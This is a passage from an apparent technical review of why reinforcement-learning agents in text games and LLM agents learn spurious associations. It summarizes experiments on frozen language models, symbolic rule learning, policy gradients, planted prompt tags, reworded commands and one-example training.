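### Preserving what a language model knows about words

A pretrained language model already represents "study" and "office" as similar words. Training on a game's rewards can change these representations. Gruppi and colleagues compared agents that kept the language model's original weights with agents that updated them using rewards. The agents with fixed weights scored higher in training and also did better on reworded games.

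Gruppi and colleagues call the problem semantic degeneration and give two reasons. First, the language model adapts to the words that occur together in rewarded situations. In *Zork I*, the vectors for "egg" and "nest" moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. Second, the rest of the agent learns from the language model's vectors. If those vectors keep changing, the same room description produces a different input from one episode to the next, and what the agent learned earlier no longer applies.

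The low training scores support the second reason more than the first, because an agent that had only overfitted should do well in training and badly on new text. Aissi and colleagues' results also suggest that the problem depends on the training method. After their two smallest models learned from rewards in the same family of household games, their success rate rose from at most 45% to over 90%. Those models trained for 500,000 steps, while Gruppi and colleagues' household agents had 100 episodes of at most 50 steps each. The two studies also used different models and learning algorithms, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

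Freezing the language model does not prevent spurious associations. The layers above it still learn from rewards, and they can link the fixed vector for "study" to "go west". The link might extend to "office", because its vector is similar. A frozen model's main advantage is that relevant words keep their meaning, so what the agent learns about one object can apply to a similar object it has never encountered.

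This advantage disappeared in the hardest household games, where the agent has to put away six or seven objects. With unfamiliar objects, the four frozen language models scored between 0.14 and 0.19, while an agent with simple GloVe word vectors scored 0.26.

Liu and colleagues tried to protect a model's existing knowledge without freezing any weights. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on example episodes from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Later training in Sokoban lowered its WebShop score only from 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with a drop from 34.4% to 15.0% without the examples. But its performance became more vulnerable in environments missing from the examples. Training in WebShop lowered its Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, whereas without the examples the score stayed at about 12.5%.

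Having the model write out its reasoning before each action also helped in most cases. After training in ALFWorld, the model that had seen example episodes succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. Liu and colleagues think a model without this step relies more on patterns specific to its training environment. However, models trained in WebShop did better in Sokoban without written reasoning.

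### Converting text into facts

If a program converts each room description into a fixed set of facts, the agent never receives the filler. Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021) did this for Coin Collector in *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*. Their agents received 26 true-or-false values, one for each fact and one for its negation. The facts covered whether the text mentioned each direction or the coin, which directions the agent had already tried, and which direction it had first come from.

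The agents trained on 50 games with a quest length of 5 and were tested on 50 unseen games with quest lengths from 5 to 25. The table shows their average test reward (maximum 1) early in training and at the end.

| Agent | Easy, early | Easy, end | Medium, early | Medium, end | Hard, early | Hard, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, LSTM | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Facts, ordinary network | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
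| Facts, logical rules | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The agents with facts also learned efficient routes. In easy games they averaged 15 steps, equal to the average length of the shortest solutions.

The rule-learning agent used a Logical Neural Network, whose units work like the logical operations AND, OR and NOT but have adjustable weights. It learned to go in an available direction that it had not tried and had not first come from. It also learned to go back the way it first came if it had tried every exit. These rules contain variables instead of room names, so they apply in any room.

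However, the ordinary network did almost as well by the end of training. The rules made learning faster, especially in hard games, but most of the improvement on new games came from the facts. In an easy game, the middle rooms along the direct route have only 12 possible combinations of two exits and an entrance. Fifty games contain about 150 of these rooms, so the agent meets each combination about a dozen times, always with the same correct answer and with no room name to memorize instead.

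The facts also supply knowledge that the text agent lacks. Kimura and colleagues decided in advance that visited directions mattered, and their program kept track of them. The experiment therefore both removes filler and adds a perfect memory for exits.

#### Learning rules from a general parser

*Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) presents NESTA, an agent designed to work without a list of facts written for each game. It uses a parser trained on other text to convert sentences into graphs of their meaning, and then into simple facts. For example, from a sentence about a golf shoe and a moccasin on a cabinet, it extracts the location of each item.

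NESTA learns a separate rule for each verb by policy gradients. The rules combine conditions through a weighted version of AND. For two conditions x and y, the output is

f(x, y) = β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)

If β and both weights are 1, the output is 1 when both conditions are true and 0 when only one is. If training lowers w₂ to zero, the condition it weights no longer affects the result. One learned rule lets the agent put x in y if it is carrying x and y is where x belongs. The rule doesn't contain the names of specific objects, such as a whisk or a dishwasher, so it can apply to objects the agent has never encountered.

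The NESTA paper and Gruppi and colleagues' paper tested agents on the same sets of household games and list the same scores for earlier methods. These are the scores in the hardest games:

| Agent | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Best earlier method, which reuses past successes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| NESTA | 0.85 | 0.94 |

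The game helped NESTA by supplying it with a list of valid commands and with facts from ConceptNet about where objects usually belong. Those facts almost give the answer when the task is to tidy a house. But they can't explain NESTA's whole advantage, because an earlier neural agent that also used ConceptNet scored only 0.19 with new objects.

NESTA also removes verbs that never contribute to the reward, such as "examine". To find them, it replays training episodes without a given verb and checks whether the total reward changes. With new objects, a version of NESTA scored 0.91 with this step and 0.60 without it. Giving the same step to a neural agent raised its score from 0.21 to 0.37. NESTA therefore keeps most of its lead when both agents use this step, but a large part of its score depends on the step.

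A learned rule can still be wrong, as when NESTA learned in one run to take any object from any container in the room. Chaudhury and colleagues changed the rule so that the agent took only objects that were in the wrong place, and its score with new objects rose from 0.85 to 1. This kind of correction is much harder in an ordinary network, where no single weight corresponds to the mistake. *EXPLORER* (2024) describes a later text-game agent that also learns rules people can inspect.

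The parser is the main limit on this approach. NESTA can only write facts using the relations in the parser's vocabulary, and NESTA's developers expect the parser to need retraining for specialized subjects such as law or finance. In the cooking games of the previous section, an agent that wrote explicit facts did slightly worse than a text agent because errors built up in its list of facts. NESTA reduces the effect of parsing errors by training on several subsets of its data and keeping the rules with the lowest training error. This raised its score in medium-difficulty games with familiar objects from 0.80 to 0.98, but made little difference in the hardest games.

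### Learning a policy without Q-values

Toledo and colleagues left the text as it was and changed the training method. They replaced Q-learning with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and made few other changes to the network. After each episode, REINFORCE updates the parameters θ for every command a that the agent issued in situation s:

θ ← θ + α (G − V(s)) ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability of the command, G is the discounted reward that followed it, V(s) is an estimate of the expected reward, and α is the step size. A command becomes more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

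In the QAit benchmark, Q-learning agents answered at most 28% of location questions correctly in new six-room houses, even with unlimited training games. Agents trained with REINFORCE did far better, both in these houses and in a harder version with 2 to 12 rooms.

| Training games | Six rooms, training | Six rooms, test | 2 to 12 rooms, training | 2 to 12 rooms, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
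| 100 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The results in Coin Collector were more mixed. In easy mode, REINFORCE needed about 100 games to match what Q-learning achieved with 500, and it kept its ability to play new games as training continued. In medium mode, REINFORCE learned nothing from 500 games with γ at 0.5, but it beat Q-learning when Toledo and colleagues raised γ to 0.9. Neither method did well with 1 or 10 games.

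A policy-gradient agent has less need for incidental words because it doesn't choose commands by estimating their value. But REINFORCE generalized well even though Toledo and colleagues' agent also estimates the value of each state, V(s), using a network partly shared with the policy, as in the agents that Raileanu and Fergus studied.

The original coincidence remains when the algorithm changes. In a policy-gradient version of the two-room model, each update still changes the weights of all the words in a room by the same amount, so the agent makes the same mistakes in new games. The QAit agent trained on 10 games fits this prediction. Its accuracy was 100% in training and 23% on the test.

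Part of the improvement may come from how the agents chose commands during testing. The REINFORCE agent drew its commands at random from its policy, while the Q-learning agents always took the command with the highest value and often got stuck. A random choice can break a loop between two rooms even if the agent has learned nothing more about either room. Testing the REINFORCE agent with its most likely commands would show how much the randomness helped. The Q-learning agents also reached at most 43% accuracy on their 500 training games, compared with 99% for REINFORCE, so much of their problem was that they failed to learn the task.

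Newer language-model agents usually train by policy gradients, and they still transfer poorly to different environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments. Within a single environment, the models generalized well from easy tasks to hard ones. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its success on hard ones rose from 17% to 78%. Transfer between environments was weaker. When the smaller model trained in ALFWorld, its score there rose by 79 points, but its average in the other four environments rose by only 5. Training the larger model in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered its WebShop score from 29 to 10. Xi and colleagues relate these differences to the background knowledge each environment requires and to changes in its observations and commands, so incidental words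 are only one possible cause.

### What each remedy needs

The experiments tested different kinds of change, so their scores do not give an overall ranking.

| Remedy | Outside knowledge needed | What changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Added random text | Text that does not affect the task | The whole environment |
| Several formats with a contrastive loss | Texts known to have the same meaning | The prompt format |
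| Frozen language model | A model trained on other text | Wording or object names |
| Predefined facts | A list of relevant facts and a record of visited exits | Maps and route lengths |
| NESTA | A parser, facts about where objects belong, and valid commands | Object names and locations |
| Policy gradients | None beyond the game's rewards | Maps and object locations |

Only the experiments with predefined facts and those with policy gradients directly test whether agents trained on a few maps generalize to new ones. Policy gradients need the least outside knowledge, but they did not solve the problem with 10 games. Predefined facts worked with 50 short games, but writing a list of the facts requires already knowing which parts of the text matter.

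Resampling the names and filler in the same 25 maps would need less knowledge, since TextWorld's generator already separates the wording from the map. Room names would then be useless for identifying a game, but an agent with memory could still recognize each map by its sequence of exits, so the maps would also have to vary.

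## Do agents built on large language models still learn such associations?

Agents built on large language models can still learn to act on meaningless words, at least when experimenters plant those words in the training questions. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions using a search engine and a Python interpreter, and put a tag on one kind of question. The agent later searched needlessly on mathematics problems that carried the same tag. It is less clear how often this happens with tags that nobody planted. Training on a single mathematics problem can also improve a language model's answers to hundreds of others, which seems to be evidence against overfitting.

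### A meaningless tag in the training questions

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. In each training run, Yang and colleagues added one tag to every question of one kind and left the other kind untagged. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 30 steps of 64 questions each, so the agent saw each question about twice and attempted it about 15 times in total.

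None of the six tags affects which tool a question needs. Three suggest searching: a WEB_INDEX label that resembles the name of a web source, a REFERENCE label, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. The other three suggest programming: a notebook cell header, the opening line of a Python script, and a CODE label.

After training, the agent received each test question with the tag and without it. The measure is the difference between the two tool-call rates:

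Δ = P(tool | question with the tag) − P(tool | question without the tag)

This is a counterfactual test, because only the incidental tokens change. If Δ is positive for a tool that the question doesn't need, the tag caused the extra calls. The table shows search rates (%) on mathematics problems after training with a search tag on the factual questions.

| Tag | Test problems | With the tag | Without the tag | Δ |
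|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| WEB_INDEX | DeepMath | 22.6 | 2.7 | 19.9 |
| WEB_INDEX | GSM8K | 40.1 | 0.9 | 39.2 |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 9.5 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 21.3 | 1.2 | 20.1 |

The agent trained on problems from DeepMath, not on GSM8K, which is a set of school-level word problems. The tags changed the search rate by at most 0.4 points before training, and by at most 1.8 points in models trained on the same questions without a tag. The larger rises therefore come from pairing the tags with questions in training.

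A needless search often does the agent no harm. With the WEB_INDEX tag, the search rate on GSM8K was 40%, yet accuracy was 83.0%, against 84.4% without the tag. The agent can ignore the search results and still answer correctly, so a reward based on the final answer does little to discourage the search. A developer who checked only the answers could also miss the problem, whereas in Coin Collector one wrong exit can lose the game and lower the score. The answer-format tag reduced GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% without it to 81.6% with it.

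### Why the code tags had little effect

The code tags, which marked the mathematics problems in training, barely changed the agent's use of Python on factual questions. The opening line of a Python script caused the largest rise, 5.2 points. But that line raised Python use by 3 to 5 points even in models that had never trained with it, so training added almost nothing to its effect.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent learned each task. During training, its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent learned to search well but did not get better at using Python, so the code tags had no new habit to trigger.

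This fits how policy-gradient training works. If attempts at a question succeed more often with a search, training makes searching more likely in response to the whole prompt, including the tag. If attempts that use Python succeed no more often than the others, training does not make using Python more likely, so the agent does not learn to associate the tag with Python.

"Competence" may not be the best name for this factor. Before any training, the model already solved about 58% of the DeepMath test problems and 90% of those in GSM8K. The difference was in how much the agent improved during training. The experiment does not show whether competence or improvement matters. An agent that already used a tool well would be the most vulnerable if competence matters, but unlikely to form new associations with the tool if improvement does.

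Yang and colleagues also swapped the tags, putting code tags on factual questions and search tags on mathematics problems. They did this to rule out a simpler explanation, that code tags are weaker than search tags.

| Tagged training questions | Kind of tag | Accuracy rose in training? | Largest rise in needless tool use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Search | Yes | 39.2 |
| Factual | Code | Yes | 3.5 |
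| Mathematical | Code | No | 5.2 |
| Mathematical | Search | No | 2.2 |

A code tag on the factual questions predicted searching as perfectly as a search tag did, but it had little effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that competence makes the association possible and that the match in meaning between tag and tool determines its strength.

The evidence that a match in meaning matters is weaker than the table suggests. The answer-format instruction had one of the largest effects, though it does not mention searching. It also came at the end of the question, while the other tags came at the start. None of the six tags was neutral, as a random string would be. A neutral tag would show whether a matching meaning strengthens the association or a conflicting one, such as a Python header on a question that needs a search, weakens it.

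### How often the tag has to be right

Yang and colleagues also varied what share of the questions with the answer-format tag were factual. At 50%, the other half were mathematical, so the tag did not help predict the question type.

| Tagged questions that were factual | Δ on DeepMath | Δ on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
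| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect nearly disappears when the share of supporting cases falls from 80% to 70%. In a linear model the decline would be gentler, because the first update to the tag's weight is proportional to the number of supporting cases minus the number of contradicting ones. For 100 tagged questions, that difference falls by only a third, from 60 to 40. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies a correlation only above a certain threshold. Each row comes from a single run, but the three runs at 80% or higher all show a clear effect and the three at 70% or lower show almost none, so the drop is probably not due to chance. The test used only one tag, so it is unknown whether other tags have the same threshold.

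Because of the threshold, developers may need more than a few exceptions. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels helped a great deal, but here, exceptions in 20% of the tagged questions left more than half of the effect on DeepMath and most of it on GSM8K.

### Penalizing unnecessary tool calls

To remove the association, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge every tool call during training. The judge received the question, the name of the tool and the text that the agent had sent to it. It counted a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. The total reward was

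reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

Two unnecessary calls therefore cancel out the reward for a correct answer. After training with this reward, the search rate on tagged mathematics problems was at most 0.3%. Accuracy on these problems also rose with all three search tags. On GSM8K, for example, it rose from 83.0% to 92.8% with the WEB_INDEX tag.

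The reported results with this reward cover only mathematics problems, which never require searching. An agent that had stopped searching would do equally well on them, so the results do not show whether the agent still searched for facts it needed. The method also depends on how well the judge matches tools to questions, much as CREST depended on word embeddings.

### Tags that nobody planted

The experiment isolates the effect of a tag well, but its scope is narrow. Yang and colleagues trained each version of the agent only once, for 30 steps, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs or determine whether longer training would strengthen or remove the association. The model is also much weaker than the best current ones, and real training data seldom contain a tag that always appears with one kind of question.

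Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for a naturally occurring case in GooseReason-0.7M, a set of multiple-choice questions in which the right option is text from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. An agent could learn to pick the option that looks human-written, but the difference is faint. A classifier that used only surface statistics, such as word rarity, ranked a real option above a generated one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

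Xin trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the original questions and another on a version with reworded options, which removed the difference. Xin then tested both copies on reworded questions in which one option had been replaced with a wrong option in its original wording. This lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the copy trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so there was no sign that the first had learned the shortcut.

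This is weak evidence that natural artifacts are harmless. After 60 training steps, both models chose the right option in at most 30% of the original four-option questions, barely above chance. According to Yang and colleagues, a model that has not learned the task should not learn the shortcut either. The test is also questionable because a language model wrote all the wrong options, so restoring the original wording of one might not attract an agent that prefers human text.

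### Changing the wording of prompts and commands

Other experiments reword relevant text without changing its meaning. Aissi and colleagues use the term "prompt overfitting", by analogy with observational overfitting, when an agent earns much more reward with the prompt format it was trained on than with another format containing the same information. They found it both in a grid world described in text and in their household tasks.

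This sensitivity existed before reinforcement learning, when the smallest model's internal vectors already depended more on the format than on the situation. Training on one format hardly changed this and taught the model little about the environment. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the household tasks rose only from 48.7% to 49.0%, whereas training with the contrastive loss raised it to 63.2%.

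Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, reworded the commands in ALFWorld, the household environment, and adjusted the game to accept the new forms. They tested two earlier agents, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, that had learned by imitating example episodes, including some from ALFWorld. Their own agent, AgentRefine, had learned from artificial environments in which the player makes mistakes and corrects them. It had never trained in ALFWorld, and all the agents were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These are the success rates in percent:

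| Wording | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.4 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| "clean … with" becomes "clean … using" (also "heat" and "cool") | 23.1 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| "take … from …" becomes "from … take …" | 17.9 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item's name and its number | 17.9 | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

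Changing "with" to "using" lowered Agent-FLAN's score by 46 points, to slightly below that of the standard Llama model. With 134 test tasks, a drop that large can't be due to chance. The standard model's score hardly changed, so the new wording was not harder in itself. Agent-FLAN must have learned to produce the old commands without connecting them firmly to their meaning.

In Fu and colleagues' own results, a version of AgentRefine trained without mistakes and corrections scored between 39% and 54% across the five wordings, about as steady as a comparable version trained with them, which scored between 40% and 57%. This casts doubt on their explanation that AgentRefine's scores are steady because of practice in correcting mistakes. A more likely reason is that neither version had learned the original ALFWorld commands.

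These agents learned by imitation, so the test does not show that reinforcement learning has the same effect. The test also changed relevant words, as Gu and colleagues did when they renamed actions. An agent that fails such a test relies too much on exact wording, but it has not necessarily associated an action with an incidental word.

### Moving to a new environment

The agents Xi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning handled harder tasks well in a familiar environment but improved much less in new ones. The table shows the average gains when each model trained in one of five environments at a time.

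| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

Some skills did transfer. After training on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, the larger model's WebShop score rose from 29 to 47. In an example from the paper, the untrained agent pastes the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one searches for the key details.

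Training in BabyAI, by contrast, lowered the larger model's WebShop score to 10. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. If so, the agent was relying on useful information that the other environments lack, rather than on an incidental word.

Their other scores do not fit this explanation well. After the same training, the larger model improved slightly in ALFWorld and by almost 6 points in the crafting game TextCraft, neither of which provides a list. The smaller model's score rose from 15 to 28 in WebShop but fell from 13 to 5 in ALFWorld. Hiding the list in BabyAI would test more directly whether the agents depend on it.

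Training in several environments caused little forgetting. When the larger model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. It scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 it scored when trained only there. Adding an environment to the training set is therefore a fairly safe way to prepare an agent for it, if the developer knows in advance where the agent will work.

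#### When the text itself is unfamiliar

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, attribute poor results in new environments to another cause, text that looks nothing like what the model read in pretraining. They measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between when predicting the next token. The puzzle game Sokoban appears as rows of symbols, with seven possible symbols for each square. Random guessing among them would give a perplexity of 7, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model's was 164.

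In Sokoban, reinforcement learning raised that model's success on a single try from 16% to 26%. But the share of puzzles it solved at least once in eight tries fell from 47% to 34%, as the agent settled on a narrower set of solutions. This did not happen in ALFWorld or WebShop, which use ordinary language. When Chen and colleagues added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the Sokoban text, success on a single try reached 53%. Deleting incidental words would not have solved this problem, because the symbols were relevant but the model could not make good use of them.

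### Training on a single mathematics problem

Training a large language model on a single problem can greatly improve its accuracy on others, although a training set of one should be the worst case if small training sets lead to spurious associations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. They filled each batch with copies of the problem, so the model attempted it 1,024 times per training step. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training it instead on 1,209 problems, including this one, raised its accuracy to 75.2%.

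The model mastered the training problem within 100 steps, and its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points over about the next 1,400 steps. It eventually overfit to the training problem, mixing correct working with multilingual gibberish in its answers, but its answers to other problems remained readable and accurate.

Much of the gain did not come from learning mathematics:

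- The model could almost solve the training problem already. Before training, 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, while the answer key said 12.8.
- The original model often gave no usable final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to better formatting, both with one problem and with the full set.
- Training that rewarded only variety in the output, with no reward for correct answers, still raised the MATH500 score to 63.4%.
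- The gain was much smaller for another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which went from 40.8% to 45.8%. The full training set raised it only to 43.2%.

Each figure is the best score that a run reached on the tests themselves, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. This includes those for the full training set, so the inflation does not undermine the comparison. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later reported that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

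These tests would not detect most spurious associations. A model that had learned to answer 12.8 whenever a problem mentions wind and a sail could still score well on MATH500, because few other problems mention them. But in text games, the same room names and filler phrases recur where a different action is right. Yang and colleagues created the same situation by putting the training tag on problems that needed a different tool.

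### How pretraining changes the argument about small samples

Earlier, the two-room model started with all its weights at zero. A pretrained model starts with weights that already encode a great deal. When many sets of weights fit the training data, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the set closest to where it started:

w = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

Here w₀ holds the starting weights. If w₀ is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one. If w₀ already fits the data exactly, y − Xw₀ is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged.

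Suppose pretraining has given the last command "go east" a weight of p and "go west" a weight of −p, where 1 would be the full general rule. All other words start at zero. Training only has to make up the difference of 1 − p, which it spreads evenly over the last command and the k incidental words. If the agent then enters room A by going west, the sum is

s = −p + (1 − p)(k − 1)/(k + 1)

| Starting weight (p) | Sum with k = 10 | Choice |
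|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | East (wrong) |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | East (wrong) |
| 0.50 | −0.09 | West (right) |
| 0.75 | −0.55 | West (right) |

The agent chooses correctly if p is greater than (k − 1)/(2k), which is always less than one half. A model that starts at least halfway to the general rule therefore chooses correctly in this case after training on just two rooms, however many incidental words they contain.

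Pretraining can also make some incidental words more harmful. So far, every word has had an input strength of 1. If one incidental word instead has strength c, training changes its weight c times as fast, and the word contributes c times its weight to the sum, so its contribution is c² times that of an ordinary word. With three incidental words per room and zero starting weights, that word supplies a quarter of the sum at strength 1 and three quarters at strength 3. If pretraining has already given the WEB_INDEX label a strong internal link to searching, this effect could explain why the label affected the agent so much more than a notebook header did. A language model is far from linear, so this is only a possible mechanism.

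#### Where one example is enough

The first part of this argument predicts that one example should help mainly when the model can nearly do the task already. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, reached that conclusion by experiment. To measure what a model can already do, they generated n answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones, and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would be right:

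pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

They found that training on a single example worked well where this figure was high from the start. On unfamiliar tasks, it usually helped with the kind of task the example came from but brought little general improvement.

Their experiments with random rewards show the same divide. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 57.5%, while correct rewards raised it to 71.0%. Random rewards lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, from 32.5% to 26.8%, while correct rewards raised it to 38.6%.

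Qwen's pretraining data may have included MATH500 questions. Given the first 60% of a question, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But leaked questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. On a set of made-up arithmetic operations that neither model could complete from memory, random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27% to 54% and Llama's from 60% to 69%.

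Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. Its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. Before this training, it could already solve 94.5% of the problems when given 256 tries at each. Some of those successes could be lucky guesses, since GSM8K answers are whole numbers, but the results suggest that training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

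The number and variety of training examples matter again for an unfamiliar task, because a model that almost never solves the task has no general rule for a single example to bring out. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 1.5% of the logic puzzles in the SynLogic collection. Wu and colleagues raised this to 42.6% with correct rewards and a full training set, but to only 10.2% with random rewards.
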